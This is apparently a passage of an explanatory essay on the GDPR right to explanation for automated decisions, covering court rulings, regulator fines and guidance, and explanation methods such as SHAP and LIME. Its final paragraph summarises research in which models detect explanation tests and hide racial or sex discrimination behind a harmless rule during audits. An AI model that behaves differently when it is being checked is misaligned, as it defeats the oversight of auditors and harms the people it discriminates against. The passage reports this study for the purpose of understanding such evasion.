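The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that such secrets deserve protection. The right to data protection is not absolute. Under Recital 63, access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets and copyright in software, but protecting those rights should not lead a company to refuse all information. A data protection authority or a court, not the company, must therefore weigh the competing interests in each case. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person receives. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance, so the Austrian rule was incompatible with the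 GDPR.

The Court adapted this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment on personal data in litigation. In that case, it held that a national court may look at such data itself and then release all, some or none of it to the other side. The procedure also protects third parties, such as the customers whose scores would have appeared on the expert's list.

Disputes over secrets may be less common than companies suggest, because a company does not normally have to reveal its full algorithm. According to *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* (Metikoš, 2025), the Advocate General therefore thought that an explanation would very rarely infringe anyone's rights. Dutch courts had already rejected most secrecy arguments from companies such as Uber and Twitter. In 2024, the bank Bunq persuaded a court in The Hague with a different argument, that customers could use an explanation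 to evade its fraud detection.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court that receives the secret material could use it to check the company's explanation. The Court of Justice spoke only of balancing interests, but an authority that has the real formula can compare it with what the company told the customer. This is the closest the ruling comes to the verification that the Advocate General wanted.

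### What was left of the 2017 denial

The Court extended the right under Article 15 to the result of a particular automated decision. Wachter and colleagues had argued that nobody could demand the reasons for such a decision under that article, a claim that no longer holds, as Metikoš also concludes. But the Court relied largely on the right to contest the decision, which Wachter and colleagues had themselves thought a likely basis for a right to explanation.

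Most of the previously described limits on the right to explanation remain. Recital 71 creates no right by itself, companies don't have to publish their code, and people can insist on an explanation only of solely automated decisions, a category that *SCHUFA* broadened. Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they can no longer decide for themselves that those secrets justify withholding an explanation.

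The Court's view of the explanation's purpose largely matches that of Selbst and Powles, but is narrower. They also had human rights law in mind, whereas the Court tied the explanation to rights under the GDPR, above all the right to contest a decision. The explanation will probably be useful to someone who suspects discrimination, but the Court did not require companies to design it for that purpose.

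### Was it a Pyrrhic victory?

Ljubiša Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has been the ruling's most persistent critic. Within a month of the judgment, he called it a Pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest automated decisions (Metikoš, 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet*).

One objection to the decision is that it excludes technical information because laypeople cannot understand it. A computer scientist working for a customer might still find an error in a formula that the customer could not use herself. Without that information, the company chooses what to explain and has an incentive to choose something reassuring. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, compares the result to a drug that calms people without helping them. The problem is worse with systems that nobody can reliably interpret, since different methods may produce contradictory explanations of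 the same model. Metikoš writes that the GDPR provides "not a right to an accurate explanation", and would prefer to require models simple enough to understand directly when the stakes are high.

The other objection is that a company can now delay an answer by sending its supposed secrets to data protection authorities or courts, which are already overloaded. Metikoš suspects that only the most patient people will ever get an answer.

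*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, is more favourable. In most EU countries people could already see the data in their credit reports, but the agencies refused to say how they weighed that data. Consumers still cannot demand the weights directly, but agencies must now show them to an authority that can pass them on. The post calls this a first step towards transparency in a very secretive business.

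Metikoš is right about verification but overstates the rest. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, but this does not stop a company from adding one or an authority from demanding one. An explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so an inaccurate one breaks the law, although the customer may never find out. The new procedure may well be slow, but CK had waited more than five years under the old rules, when a company could claim a trade secret without showing it to anyone. A company that refuses to take part in the new procedure can lose its case, as an Austrian agency soon did.

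### Austria after the ruling

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies on 11 March, twelve days after the judgment. It said agencies should expect a high standard. A generic description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the information had to address the individual's case. Agencies that claimed a trade secret might have to submit the material to the authority, and those that ignored their duties risked a fine.

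On 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the ruling to a credit agency in a case brought by someone other than CK. It had suspended the case the year before to wait for the Court of Justice's decision. The complainant had received a three-page answer from the agency in November 2018, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency denied making automated decisions and had earlier claimed that no specific scores existed. During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, both indicating "very good creditworthiness".

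The agency also invoked trade secrecy, but it never specified which information was secret and did not submit the material despite the court's repeated requests. More than six years after the complaint was filed, the court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain the logic involved and to state more precisely why it processed the data.

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, reports that the Datenschutzbehörde has also prohibited KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, from using automated scoring on a complainant in breach of Article 22, and found that the agency had not met its transparency duties.

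Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made the right harder to use. On 11 June 2026 it overturned a decision in favour of a man who had first asked the agency for his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and a poor score could have led it to automatically refuse him payment by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had thought this possibility was enough for the right to apply. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, following its own rulings since December 2025, held that Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision that actually had legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The lower court had not established whether there had been one.

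This interpretation fits the wording of Article 22(1), but people may need the agency's help to find out whether a shop relied on their score. The complainant of May 2025, with two very good scores, might also have struggled to point to a harmful decision. In April 2025 the German regional court in Bayreuth made the first problem easier to overcome. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) held that if a business pays an agency for scores, judges should presume that the score strongly influenced its decision unless someone proves otherwise.

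### Later cases in Luxembourg

The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 15(1)(h) again by December 2026. In October, Rijo still cited the judgment in CK's case as the authority on "the logic involved".

A judgment of 19 March 2026 affects access requests in general. A man had subscribed to a German company's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The law firm Reed Smith's *Access denied* explains that the Court allowed companies to refuse even a person's first request if it is abusive. The Court also made it easier to claim compensation when a company breaks the rules. It may return to credit scores in another case, since Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, reported a further request for a ruling on automated scoring under Article 22.

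## Which decisions does the right cover?

A person has a right to an explanation under the GDPR only if the case meets the three conditions from *SCHUFA*: there is a decision, a computer took it without real human involvement, and its effects on the person are legal or similarly significant. National courts and data protection authorities have worked out most of the details, often in disputes about work rather than loans.

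### What counts as a decision

Article 22 can apply to decisions made by a one-line rule, without artificial intelligence. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman applied it to Svea Ekonomi, a lender whose computer rejected applicants by age alone. The ombudsman objected that age does not show whether someone can or will repay, and ordered the company to tell applicants about the logic and its consequences. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a survey of such cases, Mike (2026) concludes that the effect on the person matters, not the design of the system. A neural network whose output affects nobody therefore falls outside Article 22, however large it is.

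It is harder to say which step in a long process is the decision. A credit score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If an employer's software discards half of the job applications before a manager reads the rest, the software has made the decision for the discarded applicants, because nobody ever looks at their applications. Mike would apply Article 22 to such filters, and also to a series of small automated steps, such as frequent changes to a credit limit, if they add up to a serious effect. Otherwise a company could escape the law by splitting one large decision into many small ones.

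### Why a token review is not enough

An employee who approves whatever the computer outputs changes nothing for the data subject. If such an approval took the decision out of Article 22, a company could avoid the article by having an employee confirm each decision. The data subject would then lose the explanation and the rights to be heard and to contest the result.

The Portuguese data protection authority applied this reasoning in May 2021 to a university that wanted to monitor exams by webcam. Software would score each student's likelihood of cheating, and professors would decide whether to investigate. The university said this left the decision to humans. The authority disagreed because the professors had no instructions for interpreting the scores or criteria for departing from them, and so might routinely approve the software's results.

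Designing the system does not count as human involvement in its decisions either. Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company, pointed out that its employees had set the parameters of the algorithm that managed its riders. Italy's data protection authority replied in June 2021 that, once the parameters were set, the algorithm ran without anyone considering individual cases.

Other companies have met the test. In January 2021 the Spanish authority found that employees of Caixabank, a large bank, used automated customer profiles but made their own decisions about credit and prices. The authority still fined the bank €6 million because it had not told customers enough about the profiles and had not obtained valid consent. In 2022 the same authority cleared the dating app Grindr, whose staff looked at automated warnings before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike doubts that a similar finding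 would be as simple today. Where moderators face millions of items a day, an authority would have to ask whether they have any real opportunity to disagree with the software.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on this problem in July 2025. It had discussed the text with other European authorities, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft. The final version contains questions for organisations under five headings: people, technology, design, process and governance (Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025)). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises what it expects:

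- reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm ignores, and know enough about AI to judge its output;
- the screen shows the data in context and does not encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily;
- reviewers see the case at a point when they can still affect it, have a manageable workload, and have real authority to overrule the system; and
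- the organisation trains them, documents its policy, and monitors figures such as how often they overrule the system.

The guidance turns a vague test into facts that an inspector can check, though it does not bind courts. The override rate can be ambiguous, because reviewers who have approved 10,000 results in a row may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may be very good. An inspector could tell which by adding some deliberately wrong results to the queue.

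A company that relies on human review will probably also have to prove that the review took place. Mike cites the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, who argues that general monitoring is not enough and that the data controller must show that a human materially intervened in the particular decision.

### How serious the effect must be

Legal effects are usually easy to recognise, but "similarly significant" effects are harder to identify, especially when a system makes many small decisions about the same person.

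Deliveroo, another delivery company, automatically ranked its Italian riders and gave those ranked higher earlier access to the busiest shifts. No single shift mattered much, but Italy's data protection authority held that the ranking had a significant enough effect because it influenced how much riders could earn. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court reached the same conclusion about automatic fines for poor performance that Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, imposed on its drivers. But it held that Uber's automatic allocation of rides had too small an effect, and that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud did not last long enough.

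Mike derives a general rule from these cases. An effect is significant if the system marks someone down, penalises them or reclassifies them in a way that affects their later opportunities, but not if it only fails to offer them a ride or a shift on one occasion. The rule is useful and explains the Deliveroo case well, but it is simpler than the case law and fits the Amsterdam rulings of 2021 better than the appeal rulings that followed.

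### The Uber and Ola judgments

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by ride-hailing drivers, all but one of them from Britain. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. In the other two cases, six drivers demanded data and explanations from Uber, and three drivers demanded them from Ola.

Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. A risk team then examined the suspicious cases, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, as the law firm De Clercq describes. The District Court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the court did so because the drivers had not disputed Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven.

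The Court of Appeal required more. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers in Kraków had, and the court found that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*). Uber also could not explain how they had influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that it had given three of the drivers a chance to respond. Those three won, but the remaining driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the court accepted as sufficient evidence of human involvement (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). This is a fairly generous test, since an interview does not prove that the interviewer could overrule the software, which would also matter under the Dutch authority's later guidance.

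Losing the account easily met the condition of significant effects, because Uber had ended its agreement with the drivers and they could no longer earn money through the app. The court also found that Uber's pricing, "taken as a whole", affected drivers considerably. Uber set a price for every ride, and together these prices determined a driver's income. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, counted five kinds of automated process that the court had placed under Article 22: allocating rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. The District Court had earlier considered the allocation of rides too minor to be covered.

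Uber therefore had to explain its matching of drivers with passengers, its prices and its average ratings, and Ola had to explain its fraud scores and the "earning profiles" it used when allocating rides. The court required both companies to disclose the factors and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reads this as a duty to explain the decision itself, contrary to what Wachter and colleagues had argued. But the court took the wording of both requirements from the European guidelines, so the information may still be of little use to an unusual driver. The court rejected the companies' claims of trade secrecy because withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

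Metikoš is more critical of the Amsterdam court's view of which decisions Article 15(1)(h) covers. The provision requires information "at least" in the cases covered by Article 22, which could mean that people may also ask about decisions a human makes with a computer's help. Austria's data protection authority had allowed one such request in 2020. The Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions, and Austria's highest administrative court has since done the same. Metikoš finds the text unclear enough to support either reading and prefers the wider one, because an algorithm may be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes.

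Uber had a month to comply with the order for access to data. In October 2023 a court found that it had not obeyed the April ruling on dismissals and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that this case concerned two drivers, from Britain and Portugal.

### The fine of August 2026

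French drivers went to the data protection authorities instead of the courts. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a collective complaint with the French authority, the CNIL, eventually on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions.

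From 2018 to 2022, Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to increase the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement in these decisions. It held that Uber had breached Article 22 by making them and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since stopped the practices.

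Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, and that it would be the second-largest under the GDPR, after a €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling yet.

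The number of drivers removed affects the size of the fine but not whether Uber broke the law. Uber has a better argument about the brief suspensions, since the District Court held in 2021 that such suspensions were not significant enough. The authority answers that a suspended driver earns nothing from the app. A few days without that income may well be significant for someone who lives on weekly earnings, and the appeal will have to test that.

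In a case that goes beyond suspensions, a Dutch foundation has sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, arguing that the company's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year (WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). The estimate is preliminary and comes from the claimant, but it is based on ride data that drivers obtained through access requests.

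### Laws for decisions that the GDPR leaves out

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so the more seriously a bank's employees review the computer's recommendations, the less a customer can demand to know about the computer. Sarra notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes this more likely, because it requires competent human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A company that complies may take its decisions out of Article 22.

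Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

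Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The list includes certain uses of AI in recruitment and management of workers, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The article excludes the entry on critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas or electricity. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Mike calls it narrower than the GDPR's protections because it does not include human intervention or a right to contest the decision. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, expect many of the questions that courts have faced under the GDPR to return under the AI Act.

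The date from which Article 86 applies is unclear. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 by delaying the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A deployer could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so people can rely on the right with confidence only from December 2027.

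Platform workers have stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers self-employed people as well as employees, and decisions that an automated system takes or supports. A platform must explain such decisions on request. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must also give written reasons no later than the day this takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or close an account, so a platform cannot rely on the GDPR's exceptions to defend a practice like Uber's automatic suspensions.

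The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a similar right. From 20 November 2026, they can request an explanation and human intervention whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. National administrative law can also help. In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court held that a ministry had to disclose the algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools and give the teachers a way to challenge the results. The court relied on general principles of public administration, not on Article 22.

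### Britain's different default

EU law bans solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed this default for most decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and makes the extent of profiling a factor in judging this. Article 22B keeps the old kind of restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other decisions, a company can rely on most ordinary grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. Article 22C requires companies to give people information about significant decisions taken about them, and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation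 what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

An applicant in Britain can therefore still challenge an automated refusal, but usually not on the ground that a computer made it. The duty to give information does not explicitly require reasons. British courts may take account of the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in CK's case when they interpret this duty, but the ruling does not bind them.

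### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Its amendments to the AI Act have become law, while those to the GDPR are still under negotiation. Two of the GDPR amendments would affect automated decisions.

One proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions, on the same three grounds as now. The rewording alone would change little, but the proposal would also loosen the contract exception. A company can currently rely on that exception only if automation is necessary, and a court may consider whether a human could have done the job as well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer count against the company. The draft's recitals add that a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated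 methods.

The other change would let a data controller refuse an access request under Article 15, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a dental patient's records, that people may request their data to prepare a lawsuit. Its judgment of March 2026 allows companies to refuse abusive requests, but a rule based on the purpose of a request could allow more refusals.

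The Commission says the package would make the rules simpler and clearer and European firms more competitive. It estimates that the whole Omnibus would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure. The case for the change to Article 22 is reasonable. An online lender that approves thousands of small loans a day could employ people to do it, but borrowers would wait longer and might not get better decisions.

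Critics say the Commission did not study how the changes would affect the people the law protects. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Commission carried out no full impact assessment, and that more than 100 civil society organisations have attacked the proposal as a covert dismantling of digital protections. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to fill this gap for the European Trade Union Institute by applying the amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and that both companies could have resisted the drivers' requests as attempts to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

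The objection about access requests is the more serious one for the right to explanation. Even if Uber had won the argument about necessity, its decisions would still have been solely automated, so it would have owed the drivers an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decisions. Refusing their access requests would have denied them that explanation. Drivers might answer that contesting an automated decision is a data protection purpose, as the Court of Justice's reasoning in CK's case suggests. But they would have just lost an income, and they would have to win that argument before getting any explanation.

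The member states' position of October 2026 drew complaints that it simplified too little and that it weakened data protection. The governments rejected a change to the definition of personal data, on which all these rights depend (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for them, said that the text would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)). Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained of a retreat from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, while Rudl (2026) saw a weakening of data protection in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

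Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Parliament has not yet settled its position. The current Article 22 and the Court's reading of it apply until the amendments become law.

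## What must an explanation contain, and can current methods supply it?

The Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied" to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. The Court has not said which facts the explanation must include, or what a company should do if its own engineers cannot explain the model. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on both questions.

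### The Dutch draft

The 31-page draft is titled *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making*. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority published it on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. The authority also discussed the text in a workshop at a privacy conference in May. The workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, gave the publication date as "later this year". No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the draft is still a regulator's provisional view.

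The authority wants companies to prepare a general explanation and a specific one. The general explanation must always be available, usually before any decision, for instance in a privacy statement. It covers the categories of personal data the company may use and the average weight of each factor. The specific explanation is for a person who asks for it, typically through an access request. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), it contains the person's data that served as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the relationship between the data and the outcome. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in that person's decision and any intermediate result, such as a risk score. The company has one month to answer, or three if the case is complex.

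Under the authority's draft, the general explanation should include average weights, and a person who asks should get the weights that applied to her. This is more than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required in 2023, when it ordered Uber and Ola to disclose weights "at an aggregate level".

Scores count as personal data even though the company produced them, so a person can ask for them too. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has complained elsewhere about hiring tests that give the employer more detailed results than the candidate, which makes it hard for the candidate to contest those results.

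Much of the draft concerns wording. The authority suggests two layers: the reader first sees the decision, its consequences, her rights and the data that mattered most, and can then click through to the details. It cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. In its example of a bad letter, the lender tells the applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved letter, the lender tells her that it has rejected her application and that the amount she asked for had the most influence. This is much clearer, but she still would not know whether the lender would have approved a request for €1,000 less.

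A company may shorten its explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system, but it may never refuse to explain. If it leaves something out, it must point to a concrete risk and tell the person that it did so, why, and that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The same standard may soon apply to many lending decisions that the GDPR does not cover. In a letter about the new consumer credit rules, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) interpreted the "clear and comprehensible explanation" that lenders must give under those rules as the same in substance as the GDPR's.

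### From insightful to opaque

The authority places models on a spectrum by how well a company can explain them. At one end are "insightful" models, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a formula with few variables. The authority gives the example of a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Such a model is linear, because each additional square metre adds the same amount, and monotone, because more space never lowers the price. It also has few interacting factors.

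A company can make the models in the middle transparent with extra work. These include long lists of rules, formulas with many variables and some neural networks. The authority describes two kinds of technique for making them transparent. One assigns a weight to each factor in a decision, and the other shows which changes in the data would have led to a different outcome.

Opaque models, at the far end, are neither linear nor monotone and often use many factors. The authority knows of no technique that explains their decisions well enough. A company that wants to use one must first establish whether it can meet its duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example of opaque models and infers that a company using an opaque model probably cannot meet this duty.

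PPC Land reports that the draft cites an interdisciplinary study of whether explanation techniques comply with the GDPR. The study found that none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, including the two that are supposed to make the middle category transparent. The authority concludes that companies may have to supplement these techniques with other information. How much they need to add depends on what the techniques can do, which is easiest to see by applying them all to a single refusal.

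### One refusal and three methods

Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 350 points, and calculates the score like this:

*score = 300 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at address*

Income is in thousands of euros a year. An applicant who earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years scores 300 + 60 − 40 + 10 = 330, so the lender refuses her. Few models are easier to understand. The lender could send her the points for each item and the threshold, and she could check the sum by hand.

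A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to be different. Any one of three changes would have secured the loan:

- no missed payment, which gives 370 points;
- an income of €40,000, which gives 350; or
- six years at her address, which also gives 350.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time, and they argued that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally. They also wanted companies to give counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, even where a human made the final decision.

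To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for data *x′* that minimise

*λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant's real data and *y′* is the score she needs. The first term is large when the altered data's score is far from *y′*, and the second is large when the altered data are far from *x*. The computer starts with a small λ and raises it, giving the first term more weight, until the new score is close enough to *y′*. The result should be the smallest change that would have led to acceptance.

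"Smallest" needs a definition, since a year cannot be compared directly with a thousand euros. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people and add up the results. If the typical variation among this lender's applicants is €8,000, one missed payment and five years, the three changes come to 1.25, 1 and 0.8, so staying longer at the address is the smallest. If time at an address typically varied by only two years, the same change would come to 2 and the missed payment would be the smallest. An unrestricted search would return neither, because half a missed payment comes to only 0.5 and brings the score to exactly 350, so the lender has to limit the search to changes that can happen.

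The smallest change may not be the one the applicant needs to hear about. If she wants to reapply soon, only the change in income helps, since she cannot undo a missed payment and the address condition would take four years to meet. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, she needs to know that it counted against her. Wachter and her co-authors therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change.

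A counterfactual also describes the model, not the world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell imagine someone who trusts people because they are Capricorns. "If you had been a Capricorn, I would have trusted you" is then true, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that six years at her address would have been enough, even if it has no evidence that people who stay put repay their loans.

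Feature attribution divides the result among the inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In a credit decision, the inputs take the place of the players, and the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among them. Suppose the average applicant earns €35,000, has 0.5 missed payments and has lived at the same address for five years. The reference score is then 375 points, which is 45 more than the applicant's score, so the method divides −45 points among the inputs.

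The method starts with the average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each swap changes the score. Because the order of the swaps can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *n*, this amounts to

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The order makes no difference in the lender's formula. Income contributes 2 × (30 − 35) = −10, missed payments −40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20, and years at the address 5 × (2 − 5) = −15.

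Three inputs give eight sets to evaluate, and thirty give more than a billion. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is a family of methods that calculate or estimate Shapley values for machine learning models. Its most general version evaluates only a sample of the sets.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to her real data most heavily. Applied to this lender, it would recover the original weights of 2, −40 and 5, because the model is already linear.

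| Input | Applicant | Value that would secure the loan | LIME | Shapley value against the average applicant | Shapley value against young applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | +2 per thousand | −10 | +4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −40 each | −20 | −20 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | +5 per year | −15 | +5 |

The last column compares her with young applicants, who on average earn €28,000, have 0.5 missed payments and have spent one year at their address, which gives a score of 341. Her two years at the address now count in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. An attribution therefore means little unless the lender also names the comparison group, and a lender that picks the group can influence which factor appears most responsible. The attributions also don't show that she was 20 points short.

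### What breaks with a neural network

If the lender replaces its formula with a neural network trained on past loans, it no longer has any points to send the applicant, so it depends on current methods for explaining the network's decisions.

The first problem is that the inputs interact. Suppose the network behaves like the old formula but subtracts another 30 points from anyone who has missed a payment and has lived at their current address for less than three years. The applicant's score falls to 300. Shapley values split the extra 30 points evenly, so the missed payment now gets −35 and the address −30. But without the missed payment, she would have regained the original 40 points and all of the extra 30, not just 15 of them. The attributions add up correctly but mislead her about how a change would have affected her score. A real network may contain a great many such interactions that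 nobody has listed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently flexible models, methods whose attributions add up in the way SHAP's do can be no better than random guessing at showing how the model responds when an input changes. They also found that, for a definite question about a model, running it many times on altered data can work better than a complicated attribution method.

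Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four real datasets. They measured whether two methods identified the same most important features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers asked data scientists how they dealt with this, many described rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

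Some of this disagreement occurs even with the lender's original formula. One of the six methods multiplies each input by the slope of the model at that point. It would give the applicant +60 for income, −40 for the missed payment and +10 for the address, which makes income the most important factor and a favourable one. SHAP ranked income last, at −10. Both results are correct, but SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the other method in effect compares her with someone whose inputs are all zero. Anyone can see this from the formula. A network has no such formula to look at, and a lender could run several methods and send her whichever result it preferred.

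A dishonest company can also build a model that deceives the explanation method. The usual versions of LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial data, often with combinations of features that no real person would have. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell such data from real cases. They then built models that discriminated by race or sex on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when the detector recognised a test. The explanations showed the harmless feature as the basis for the decisions, while decisions on real cases remained just as biased. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The datasets included German credit records and the records of American defendants. The trick would be hard to hide from an inspector who could examine the whole system.

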